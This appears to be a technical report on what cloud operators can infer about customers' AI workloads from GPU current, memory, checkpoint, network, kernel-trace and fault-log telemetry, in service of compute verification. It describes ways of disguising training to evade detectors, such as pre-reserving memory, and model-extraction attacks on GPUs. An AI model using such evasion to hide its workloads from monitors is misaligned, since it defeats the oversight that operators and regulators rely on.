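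Their main dataset has 930 five-second recordings. It covers 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying data and leaving the GPU idle. They calculated 30 features from each recording, mostly describing how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. A classifier first labeled each recording as AI or non-AI and then, if AI, as training or inference.

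The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on language models it hadn't seen before, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common class. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's weights at the end of a step. This update depends mostly on memory and draws less power than the forward and backward passes before it, and inference has no similar step. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested attempts to disguise training. An improved detector still caught most of them, though one kind was considerably harder to recognize.

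Accuracy barely depended on the extreme sampling rate and was still 95 percent at 38,000 readings per second. But that rate is thousands of times higher than the ten readings per second available from DCGM, so the result doesn't carry over to the records operators already keep.

The result may not carry over fully to real inference services either. In every inference recording, the model processed text without generating any. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two versions of the published classifier on new recordings from an H200. One labeled all the prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time but missed some of the actual training.

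Kimpson tried a different approach that requires no examples of training. The customer declares what it will run, and the inspector records the current during that work. A program learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm when later readings don't resemble it. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, and the declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. On the test day, the program caught all 188 periods of undeclared training that counted toward the result, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

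An alarm in this system means that the work was undeclared, which covers more than training. When the GPU ran ordinary, undeclared non-AI programs, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. The recordings of declared work also have to be complete. When they left out prompt reading, the program flagged all of it, and when they came from only one day, it flagged 29 percent of the token generation on other days. These tests used one GPU and one 168-million-parameter model, whereas cloud customers constantly change their models and software and seldom tell the operator in advance.

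Cloud operators don't routinely install probes like these, so the two studies show how much information a GPU's supply current contains, not what operators can see now. Fitting the example customer's cluster would take 2,048 probes, each clamped to the cables inside a server. At 10 million readings per second and two bytes per reading, they would produce about 106 million gigabytes in 30 days. Sampling at 38,000 readings per second would cut that to about 400,000 gigabytes. A large operator could store that much, but would still have to open every server to install the probes.

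## Can an operator infer the size or design of a model?

The example customer's compute budget could train either a 70-billion-parameter model or a much smaller one on more text, and power readings wouldn't distinguish the two. Memory readings mostly put a ceiling on the model's size, because every parameter takes up memory, but for a large customer the ceiling is too high to be much use. Records of individual kernels can reveal a model's layers and their widths, but operators don't routinely collect these records.

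### Memory during training

Training needs far more memory than the weights alone occupy. Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. In mixed-precision training, the GPU does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so that small adjustments aren't lost to rounding. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way to divide all this data among many GPUs, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure.

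| Training state | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The GPUs also need room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses later:

training memory ≈ 16 bytes × parameters + activations

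*ZeRO* gives the example of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its 16-bit weights take up only 3 GB, yet standard software couldn't train it on a 32 GB GPU. The formula accounts for most of the difference, since it puts the training state at 24 GB before activations.

The 1.12 terabytes (TB) of training state for a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 14 H100s to hold it. If it were spread evenly over the example customer's 2,048 GPUs, each GPU would hold about 0.55 GB, less than 1 percent of its memory.

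Activations can easily exceed that. Suppose the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so it represents each token with 8,192 numbers. To save memory, the software might keep only the input to each layer and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. It would store 2 × 80 × 8,192 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, per token. With batches of 4 million tokens, each GPU handles about 2,000 tokens per step and needs 2.6 GB for activations. If the software kept all the intermediate results, it would need roughly 17 times as much, or about 45 GB. One GPU's memory reading therefore depends much more on the batch size and the software's settings than on the size of the model.

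It also depends on how the software divides the training state. Developers often keep several copies of the model, each spread over a group of GPUs and working on its own part of the batch. All the layouts below would fit on the example customer's cluster, though the third would leave little room for activations.

| Model | Layout | Training state per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | One copy across 2,048 GPUs | 0.55 GB |
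| 70 billion parameters | 32 copies, each across 64 GPUs | 17.5 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 128 copies, each across 16 GPUs | 70 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 256 copies, each across 8 GPUs | 14 GB |

A smaller model can take up more memory per GPU than a larger one. An operator that sees 14 GB of training state on each GPU can't tell whether the GPUs hold many copies of a small model or a few copies of a large one.

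### Memory during inference

A finished model has no gradients or optimizer data, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs only 140 GB for its weights at 16-bit precision. It also needs a key-value cache. When a language model generates a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones in the conversation. To avoid recalculating the earlier tokens every time, it stores two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values:

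cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Each layer of the model has parallel units called heads that compare tokens, and the cache stores a key and a value for every token in each key-value head. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every key or value consists of 128 numbers. At 16-bit precision, each token in a conversation adds about 0.33 MB to the cache. One conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 2.6 GB, and 64 of them take up about 168 GB, which is more than the model's weights. A model of the same size with 64 key-value heads per layer, as in some older designs, would need eight times as much memory for its cache.

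Inference software usually reserves cache memory in advance, so the memory reading does not rise and fall with the number of users. If the software instead requested this memory only as needed, the lowest reading, when nobody was using the service, would be a fair estimate of the size of the weights.

### Why the same reading fits many models

vLLM, a popular program for running language models, has long reserved about 90 percent of a GPU's memory at startup by default. JAX, Google's software for building and training models, has long reserved 75 percent. On an H100, these settings would produce readings of about 72 GB and 60 GB almost regardless of the model. A 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU might use 14 GB of its 72 GB for weights and the rest for cache. A 70-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs would use 17.5 GB on each for weights, and every GPU would still report 72 GB.

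Reserving memory in advance can also hide how it fills up over time. In the experiments for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a disguised training program evaded an early classifier by reserving its memory before it needed it. In response, Rahman and Tajdari added two inputs, the change in memory over the first 30 seconds and the time memory took to level off. These inputs helped identify training, but they don't measure the model's size or design.

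Even an operator that knew exactly how much memory the weights occupied would have to guess how many bits each weight used. Developers often quantize finished models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. If the weights fill 140 GB, the model could have 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 140 billion at 8 bits or 280 billion at 4 bits.

Adding up memory across servers can instead lead the operator to overestimate a model's size. If the example customer ran one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on each of its 256 nodes, the weights would occupy about 36 TB in total. An operator that assumed they belonged to a single model would estimate 18 trillion parameters.

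Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison between memory and computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. All 671 billion take up memory, while the arithmetic depends on the 37 billion. An operator could correctly estimate the total from memory use and the number used per token from computation, and the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 18.

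The figure of 16 bytes per parameter isn't universal either. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes two optimizers, Adafactor and SM3, that need less memory than Adam. Muon, a newer optimizer that several developers have adopted, keeps one running average for most weights, while Adam keeps two. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It needs little more than 2 bytes per parameter, or less if the original weights are quantized, so a LoRA job can look like inference in a memory reading.

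Some of the training state may be stored outside the GPU. With the offloading method in *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023), the GPU keeps 16-bit weights, while the server's main memory holds the 32-bit copy and the optimizer data, and the CPU updates the weights. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes a later version, ZeRO-Infinity, that can also use solid-state drives. The GPU's memory counters don't include offloaded data, but offloading leaves other evidence in increased PCIe traffic and CPU load.

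### The ceiling that remains

A model in use has to fit in the available memory, so an operator can still calculate its maximum size. The figures below don't subtract the memory used by activations or cache, so they are somewhat too high.

| Hardware | GPU memory | Largest model trained with Adam at 16 bytes | Largest model running at 16 bits | Largest model running at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
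| One H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion | 40 billion | 160 billion |
| One node | 640 GB | 40 billion | 320 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Example customer | 164 TB | 10 trillion | 82 trillion | 330 trillion |

A single node's ceiling of 40 billion parameters means the customer couldn't train all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model there by the standard method. However, if the server offloads everything except the 16-bit weights to 2 TB of main memory, which takes 14 bytes per parameter, the ceiling rises to about 140 billion. Training would probably be very slow, but an operator couldn't rule it out from the GPU's memory alone.

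The ceiling barely narrows the possible size of the example customer's model. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic puts the largest current models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so any of them would fit on 2,048 GPUs. The compute estimate gives a tighter practical limit. At 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters could process only about 35 billion tokens, or 3.5 per thousand parameters, and few developers would train a model on so little text.

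A low memory reading can lower the estimate of the model's maximum size. If every GPU in the cluster reported only 2 GB in use during a training job, the total would be about 4.1 TB, so a model trained with Adam and without offloading could have at most 256 billion parameters. A high reading doesn't set a minimum size, because a job can reserve a large amount of memory even for a tiny model.

### Checkpoints and network traffic

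An operator may be able to infer a model's size better from its checkpoint files than from GPU memory use. A full checkpoint contains the 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages, which take 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. The software normally saves only one copy of the model, even if the GPUs were training several, and encryption hides the contents without changing the size much.

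An operator that sells storage must measure how much each customer stores to bill for it. If the example customer added 840 GB every few hours, at the same times as its power draw dipped, the operator could reasonably guess that it was training a model with about 70 billion parameters. That guess could be too low by a factor of six, since a file containing only the 16-bit weights of a 420-billion-parameter model would be the same size. Customers can also save checkpoints to drives inside the rented servers, which wouldn't appear on the storage bill.

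Network traffic provides another rough estimate. GPUs that hold copies of the same model often combine their gradients by passing data around a ring. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the standard formula for the amount each device sends:

bytes sent = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients

N is the number of devices. For a large ring, this is about twice the size of the gradients, or 4 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 280 GB per step. If the ring passes through all eight GPUs in a node before moving to the next one, about 280 GB leaves each node. At the 3,200 gigabits per second that AWS lists for these servers, the transfer would take 0.7 seconds of the 2.1-second step calculated earlier.

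An operator that knew both the traffic and the length of a step could divide the bytes per step by four to estimate the number of parameters. Google collects byte counts without an agent, but measuring step length requires a fast power meter or readings from inside the customer's system. An operator that knew only the average traffic and the average rate of computation could estimate the batch size but not the model size. Traffic per step grows with the number of parameters, and arithmetic per step grows with the number of parameters times the tokens in a batch, so the number of parameters cancels out of the ratio between them.

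The division by four also assumes a particular layout. Exchanging gradients as 32-bit numbers doubles the traffic. If the GPUs divide the weights among themselves and gather them again for each pass, the traffic is closer to 6 bytes per parameter. If each node holds only a sixteenth of the layers, the gradient traffic falls to about a sixteenth. An operator could narrow down these possibilities by comparing the estimate with the size of the checkpoints, but it would still be making an educated guess about software it hadn't seen.

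### What a kernel trace contains

A kernel trace lists the kernels a GPU ran, in order, with the time each one took. Some traces also include how much data each kernel read and wrote. A language model is mostly a stack of nearly identical layers, so its trace repeats the same group of kernels once per layer. An analyst can count the repetitions to find the number of layers and use the amount of data in each kernel to estimate the width. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, these two numbers roughly determine the size:

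parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width<sup>2</sup>

With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this gives 64 billion parameters, which is close to the example model's 70 billion. The trace is much more informative than a memory total because unused memory and extra copies of the model don't affect it. But a GPU that holds only an eighth of each matrix will run smaller kernels, and one that holds only some of the layers will show fewer repetitions. The analyst would have to know how the developer divided the model, or compare traces from several GPUs.

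### Early attacks on image models

Much of the early research on GPU traces concerned stealing image-recognition models from devices that an attacker could physically open. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker can observe the PCIe link and the connection to the GPU's memory, and can therefore see when and where data moves but not the data itself. In their experiments, the researchers got the same kind of information by running NVIDIA's profiler on a K40, an older GPU, instead of tapping the wires.

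A single layer can run more than ten kernels, and different types of layer can look alike. When the program classified kernels one at a time, it got about 30 percent wrong. Hu and colleagues improved on this with a speech-recognition method that uses the surrounding sequence to resolve uncertain cases. They trained it on randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known image models. The error rate ranged from 1.7 percent for VGG19 to 13.2 percent for a large NASNet, a much more complicated design. This rate counts missing, extra and wrong layers as a share of the true number of layers.

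The method recovered the structure of the models but not their weights, and more than one set of layer sizes could fit the same trace. Hu and colleagues still used the structure in an attack, building substitute models to design images that would make the original model give a chosen wrong answer. The attack worked 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 to 43 percent using substitutes from standard model families. The paper later appeared under the better-known name *DeepSniffer*.

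In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) went further by reading the contents of PCIe traffic. They connected a protocol analyzer between the processor and three consumer GPUs and had each model classify one image. Within 5 to 17 minutes, they reconstructed the complete models, including the weights. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

The complete recovery was possible because the traffic was unencrypted and contained the weights. The three models were a small digit recognizer, a VGG and a ResNet, all tiny by current standards. A cloud operator owns its servers, so it has the physical access that both attacks require. But fitting a bus analyzer to one would be a deliberate attempt to extract customer content, and neither experiment is much evidence of what routine telemetry contains.

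*EZClone* (2023) needed much less information because it only had to choose from a list of known designs, which is much easier than describing an unknown one. It identified the 36 image architectures in a standard PyTorch library with 100 percent accuracy, using as few as three measurements from a profile of the GPU's kernels. It took less than a minute per architecture and also worked on pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed. However, a company's unreleased model wouldn't be on the list.

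### Recent work on language models

*Energon* (2025) applied a similar approach to transformers, using GPU power and temperature instead of kernel records. Transformers produced a distinctive staircase pattern in both readings. A classifier identified a language model's family with 95 percent accuracy and a vision model's with 91.25 percent. Operators do collect power and temperature, so this result is more relevant to them than the bus attacks. However, a family can include models of very different sizes, and the classifier can only identify families it was trained on. A training run spread over 2,048 GPUs would also produce a more complicated signal, with pauses for communication between nodes.

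An operator with kernel-level counters could also learn something about how people are using a model. *MoEcho* (2025) used one of NVIDIA's Nsight tools to read an A6000 GPU's performance counters while the GPU ran a mixture-of-experts model. The number of threads showed how many tokens went to each expert. The paper treats this as a threat to users' privacy because the tokens in a prompt influence which experts the model uses.

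*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking a model's size, but published descriptions of it disagree. A later paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, says Wave used 24 counters per kernel to identify inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, and that this added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. But the code and instructions released with Wave (sept-usc, *Wave*) describe a test of whether a model is as large or as small as someone claims. The instructions don't mention identifying types of workload, and they give no overall accuracy or slowdown. The later paper also cites Wave under a different title. Given these discrepancies, the 87 to 93 percent figure shouldn't be quoted as a measure of how accurately Wave estimates size.

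The size test uses measurements from NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, including how much data certain kernels load. A program searches for a model that fits these measurements but breaks the claimed limit, such as one smaller than a claimed minimum. In the experiments, the claimed minimum was either 75 percent of the true size, which makes the claim true, or 125 percent, which makes it false. The program should find a smaller model that fits only when the claim is false.

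Xu and colleagues ran these tests with versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on two consumer GPUs and an H100. Each run generated only two tokens, so the check requires only a short period of observation. They also tested whether splitting a model's layers into smaller operations could hide that the model exceeded a claimed maximum. That test used layers 1,024 wide, an eighth of the width in the 70-billion-parameter example.

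This approach is more useful to a regulator than guessing a model's size from nothing, because the developer has already provided a number to check. But it would need the developer's cooperation, because few customers would accept a large slowdown or let an operator run a profiler inside their system without a good reason. Checking a few tokens would add much less overhead than monitoring a month of work, but the customer could run a different model after the check.

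### Who has kernel traces?

Profiling can slow a program down less than the figures for Wave suggest. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nsight and PyTorch's profiler add 10 to 20 percent overhead. The difference probably comes mainly from what the tools record, since noting when each kernel starts and stops takes much less work than collecting two dozen counters for every kernel. Even 10 percent is too much for continuous use on expensive GPUs, so Alibaba, where many of the *StriaTrace* researchers work, used these profilers only to investigate serious problems.

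StriaTrace reduces the overhead to about 1 percent by recording only kernel runs and memory copies on the GPU, along with a few CPU events. By the time of the paper, it had run continuously for six months on more than 1,700 instances, which supported two of Alibaba's main language-model services and handled more than 180 million requests a day. It analyzes the traces locally and sends detailed records to the central system only when something is unusually slow. Kernel tracing can therefore be routine at a company that runs its own inference service.

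However, StriaTrace works inside vLLM, the program that runs the model. An operator that rents out GPUs normally has no access to that program and cannot easily add a tracer to a virtual machine with passed-through GPUs. On the example customer's cluster, the operator might well have memory totals, either from a managed cluster's ordinary monitoring or from an agent the customer had installed. It would be unlikely to have kernel traces unless the customer had shared a profile to get help with a slow job.

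Customers can also restrict access through confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect a program's memory even from the server's operating system. According to Anthropic, debugging features such as traces and counters don't work inside the protected environment. But timing can still reveal a model's design. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) interrupted programs running inside a protected environment on Intel CPUs, timed their instructions, and recovered the models' architecture with 93.6 to 97.3 percent accuracy. They assumed an attacker with full control of the host, and the attack was on CPUs rather than GPUs.

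An operator that sells a managed inference service may run the serving software itself and could trace every kernel. It would have little reason to infer the model's size from a trace, because the model's files would already be on its servers. What the operator learns about the model would then depend more on its contract with the customer than on the limits of its telemetry.

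## What do fault and interruption logs reveal?

The records every operator keeps to find and repair broken hardware can show which of a customer's servers were working together, even though few operators can trace the customer's kernels. In most large training runs, one failed GPU stops the job on every server, but when each server runs its own copy of a trained model, a failure stops only that copy.

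### What operators log

An Xid message, the driver's fault report, gives the GPU's position in the server, the error number and some error-specific details, according to NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*. A separate line gives the GPU's permanent identifier. A sample message from Dell also has fields for the process ID and name of the program involved. Both fields read "unknown" in the sample, but if the name were that of a well-known inference server, it would reveal more about the workload than the error itself.

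The names below come from NVIDIA, and the remedies mostly from Google Cloud.

| Xid | NVIDIA's name | What usually happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | MMU error | A program tried to use memory it had no right to use | Debug the program |
| 48 | Double-bit error | Two bits flipped in memory, too many for the GPU to correct | Reset the GPU or reboot |
| 79 | GPU has fallen off the bus | The driver lost contact with the GPU | Send the server for repair |
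| 94 | Contained error | An error affected only one program | Restart that program |
| 119 | GSP timeout | The small processor that manages the GPU stopped responding | Update the driver, or replace the virtual machine |

A single code is often ambiguous. NVIDIA publishes rules for reading codes in combination, and some depend on which codes are absent.

GPU memory corrects single flipped bits automatically. After a worse error, the GPU replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare. Once the spares for that part of the memory run out, the GPU needs to be replaced. The count of replaced rows mainly measures wear, so it reveals little about what the GPU is computing.

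Operators also log failed network links, overheating GPUs and server replacements, and often open a repair ticket. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tickets for a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Each ticket records the affected GPU, the type of fault, when it occurred and, if available, when the ticket closed. Hardware accounted for 41 percent of tickets, the building or its environment for 13 percent, and software for 46 percent.

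Sun and colleagues used the readings before each ticket to predict failures. A change of workload can alter a GPU's temperature and power as much as an approaching fault does, so their program compares each GPU with others on the same server running the same task. An operator with such a system has to record which GPUs share a task, even if it is only interested in repairs.

The operator may learn of the fault even if the Xid message never leaves the customer's virtual machine. When a GPU disappears, a Dell server can record a fatal bus error in its own hardware log. Google says it detects some Xid errors itself, along with GPUs that have run out of spare memory rows, but doesn't explain how.

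Hardware records can also show faults that produce no Xid message. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied two Meta clusters where automatic checks run on every node every five minutes. On the larger cluster, 57 percent of failures in the PCIe connection to a GPU had no corresponding Xid error.

### Why one fault can stop 256 nodes

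GPUs in a training run wait for one another at every step, so the whole job crashes or hangs if one fails. The developer's software then replaces the bad node, loads the last checkpoint on all the nodes and resumes training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this routine for a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 GPUs, with four spare nodes on standby, and reports hardware problems almost every week.

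Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes what the company recorded while monitoring the training of a 102-billion-parameter model for 55 days on 60 nodes, each with eight B200 GPUs. During stable training, average GPU utilization stayed above 99 percent, except for a short dip about every two hours and 13 minutes when the job saved a checkpoint. After a restart, the nodes read data from storage for about half an hour before training resumed. If an automatic restart failed, the next attempt typically began 11 minutes later.

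The storage records can also be used to check the earlier estimate that a full checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter. Each checkpoint was about 1,295 GB, which at that rate implies 108 billion parameters, within 6 percent of the true figure.

An inference service usually fails differently. If the example customer ran a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on each node, a GPU failure would take down one copy, and the other 255 would keep serving users. The table below assumes 29 single-node faults in 30 days, roughly what Meta's experience suggests for a cluster of this size.

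| Workload on the 256 nodes | Faults | Nodes stopped by each fault | Total node stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 29 | 256 | 7,424 |
| 64 experiments on four nodes each | 29 | 4 | 116 |
| 256 separate copies of a finished model | 29 | 1 | 29 |

The number of faults is the same in every row because it depends mainly on the hardware. The workloads differ in how many nodes stop together.

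However, some inference services also stop as a group. According to *LUMEN* (2026), losing one worker halts every GPU that shares the same copy of the model. This usually means a few GPUs, but a large mixture-of-experts model can run across hundreds. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) says that in many current systems, one failure restarts the entire inference job. An operator could mistake a job that restarts this way for training. This should happen less often if services adopt designs like the one in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026), where the remaining GPUs keep running.

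A training run can also avoid stopping completely when a GPU fails. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that divides a run into several replicas of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue without it. On about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. Each replica has thousands of GPUs, so the example customer's whole cluster would be about the size of one replica. But a customer could use the same method with smaller replicas, which would make its run look more like a set of separate jobs.

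A shared restart doesn't show that the work involves AI, either. A weather simulation spread over 256 nodes usually needs all of them too, and may restart from a saved state.

### How often does a large run fail?

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, and its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times over a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. The breakdown below also uses two figures from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the last three rows follow by subtraction.

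| Cause | Share of unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPUs, including NVLink errors | 30.1% |
| GPU memory | 17.2% |
| Other GPU problems | 11.4% |
| Other confirmed or suspected hardware problems | About 19% |
| Everything else | About 22% |

A simple model translates this record to other cluster sizes. Suppose each GPU causes failures at a constant rate λ, independently of the others. The chance that one GPU gets through time t without a failure is e<sup>−λt</sup>, and the chance that N GPUs all do is e<sup>−Nλt</sup>. The average time between interruptions is therefore:

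time between interruptions = 1 ÷ (N × λ)

Doubling the number of GPUs halves the time. Meta's figures work out to one interruption per 2,112 GPU-days, or almost six years for a single GPU. For the example customer, the result is:

2,112 days ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1.03 days

That is about 29 interruptions in 30 days. This calculation scales up interruptions from every cause, although software bugs don't necessarily become more common on a bigger cluster. Hardware problems alone would cause about 23 interruptions.

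Kokolis and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 11 months of data from Meta's two research clusters, and it matched the measured times between failures well for most jobs of more than 32 GPUs. However, they project 1.8 hours between failures for a 16,384-GPU job, which implies 29 hours for a 1,024-GPU job, but they measured an average of 7.9 hours at that size. One 1,024-GPU job in their data failed and restarted 35 times, which may explain some of the gap.

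The rate varies much more between clusters. In the table below, a node-day is one node running for one day, and the last column applies each rate to the example customer's 7,680 node-days.

| Source | Hardware | Interruptions per 1,000 node-days | Expected in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | 29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 18 |
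| Kokolis and colleagues, general cluster | 16,000 A100s | 6.5 | 50 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, vision cluster | 8,000 A100s | 2.3 | 18 |
| Lablup | 480 B200s | 7.1 | 55 |

The definitions differ somewhat, since Kokolis and colleagues count only failures they could attribute to the infrastructure, while Lablup's figure covers every abnormal end to a run. But the rates for the two A100 clusters differ almost threefold, even though the clusters have the same design and the same definition applies to both. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the work on the general cluster may have put more strain on its GPUs.

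The 2026 figures from Salpekar and colleagues also show that the causes changed. GPU memory was the leading cause, at 22.9 percent, followed by PCIe devices at 18 percent. Faulty GPU computation, formerly the top cause, had dropped to 7.4 percent after Meta fixed specific faults and removed bad GPUs more aggressively.

Their results also raise doubt about whether the interruption rate holds for very large clusters. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and eight GPUs per server, a run on 100,000 GPUs should fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes and don't explain the difference. Either larger clusters fail disproportionately often or the two figures measure different things.

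### Errors that don't stop a job

An operator can't measure interruptions by counting errors, because some errors don't end the job they hit. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) matched error logs with job records on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. On Delta's A100 GPUs, an NVLink error had a 54 percent chance of ending the job it hit. An error in the processor that manages the GPU almost always ended the job, and one such error took its node out of service for 23 hours.

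Delta's H100s had one uncorrectable memory error per 88,768 GPU-hours, about 3.2 times the rate of its A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100s' larger memory. At that rate, the example customer would see about 17 such errors in 30 days, whereas extrapolating from the Llama 3 record gives only about five interruptions from memory faults. The gap may be partly because Delta's H100s were fairly new and were a different version from Llama 3's, with 96 GB of memory. Some of the errors also did no lasting harm. The GPUs recovered from or contained 92 percent of them, although containing an error can end the affected program.

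Conversely, jobs sometimes stop without leaving a clear hardware record. Lablup identified 21 failures at individual nodes, and only ten had an Xid error that showed where and when the failure occurred. In four of the 21, the node kept working but had become slow enough to hold back the whole run.

### Estimating a job's size from its restarts

An operator with power or network readings for every node can estimate the size of a job directly:

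1. Take the time of a fault from the hardware log or repair ticket.
2. Find the nodes whose activity dropped soon afterward and later resumed together.
3. Repeat this for several faults on different nodes, and group the nodes that always stop together.

One fault that stops many nodes may not mean they were running the same job, because a failed switch or power supply can stop several unrelated jobs at once. For the example customer, three or four faults that each stopped all 256 nodes would be strong evidence of a single job. Network traffic can reveal a hung job sooner than its logs, which may record nothing until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*.

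The group may be slightly smaller than the customer's order. Lablup's cluster had 63 nodes, but the training job used 60 and kept three as spares.

Someone with only a list of restart times, such as an auditor reading a training log, would have to estimate the number of GPUs from how often restarts occurred, which is much less reliable. At the rate for Meta's general A100 cluster, 29 interruptions in 30 days would imply about 1,200 GPUs. At Meta's 2026 rate, they would imply about 3,400. Even with the right rate, the number of interruptions would typically vary by about five in either direction by chance.

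Deliberate restarts can add to the error in estimating a cluster's size from its interruptions. In three months, ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for managing training jobs and recovering them after failures, identified 38,236 failures with clear error messages and 5,948 without, such as hangs. Developers also restarted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, which made up 17.3 percent of all recorded incidents. One job on about 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. An auditor who counted all 27 restarts as failures and applied Llama 3's failure rate would estimate a cluster of about 5,700 GPUs.

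An operator may be able to recognize deliberate restarts. If all 256 nodes stop and resume together several times without a hardware fault, the customer is probably changing its code or settings. A company updating an inference service would more likely replace a few copies at a time so users don't notice.

### Why the failure rate keeps changing

New hardware often has problems that engineers fix over time. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform for newly introduced accelerators. Between March and July 2025, the longest that a large job ran without failing rose from 24 hours to 80, while jobs used 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators throughout. An auditor who estimated job size by assuming a fixed failure rate per accelerator might have concluded that the jobs had shrunk by two thirds. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports a similar improvement on Meta's new AMD GPUs, where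 the rate of training failures fell by more than half from its peak.

Burn-in, the testing of hardware before customers use it, removes some weak parts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters in which every new or repaired node must pass a 2 to 2.5 hour test that puts its GPUs, processors and network connections under heavy load. If a provider skips such tests, its customers will probably see more early failures.

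Repair policy matters because failures aren't independent. In Lablup's ten cases with a clear Xid error, one node failed three times and another failed twice, so two of the 63 nodes accounted for half the cases. Removing each of those nodes after its first failure might have prevented three of the ten. Restart loops also inflate the failure count. One Lablup job trained successfully for 25 hours and then failed 30 times in a row, a streak that an analyst should count as one event.

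Monitoring can change the apparent failure rate even if the hardware stays the same. Kokolis and colleagues found that each new health check tended to raise the recorded rate by exposing faults that had probably existed before. On their general cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year. At those rates, the example customer would have 19 to 134 interruptions in a month.

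Replacement records miss many failures because the hardware often doesn't need replacing. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance data on 19 large training jobs, in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In another study it cites, of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent.

Some software restarts the training processes without ending the job in the scheduler, so the scheduler's log can miss faults. In the example customer's sample entry, a job ran on all 256 nodes for over six days before a GPU failed. At the Llama 3 interruption rate, a job of that size would have about a one in 500 chance of running that long without an interruption. More likely, the job had recovered from several unrecorded faults, or its hardware was unusually reliable.

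### What the logs leave out, and what support files add

Ordinary fault records don't contain the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. Even the cause of a fault is often unclear. Wan and colleagues examined a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of the 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from the customer's code and 21 from the infrastructure, and the two kinds can look the same in the logs.

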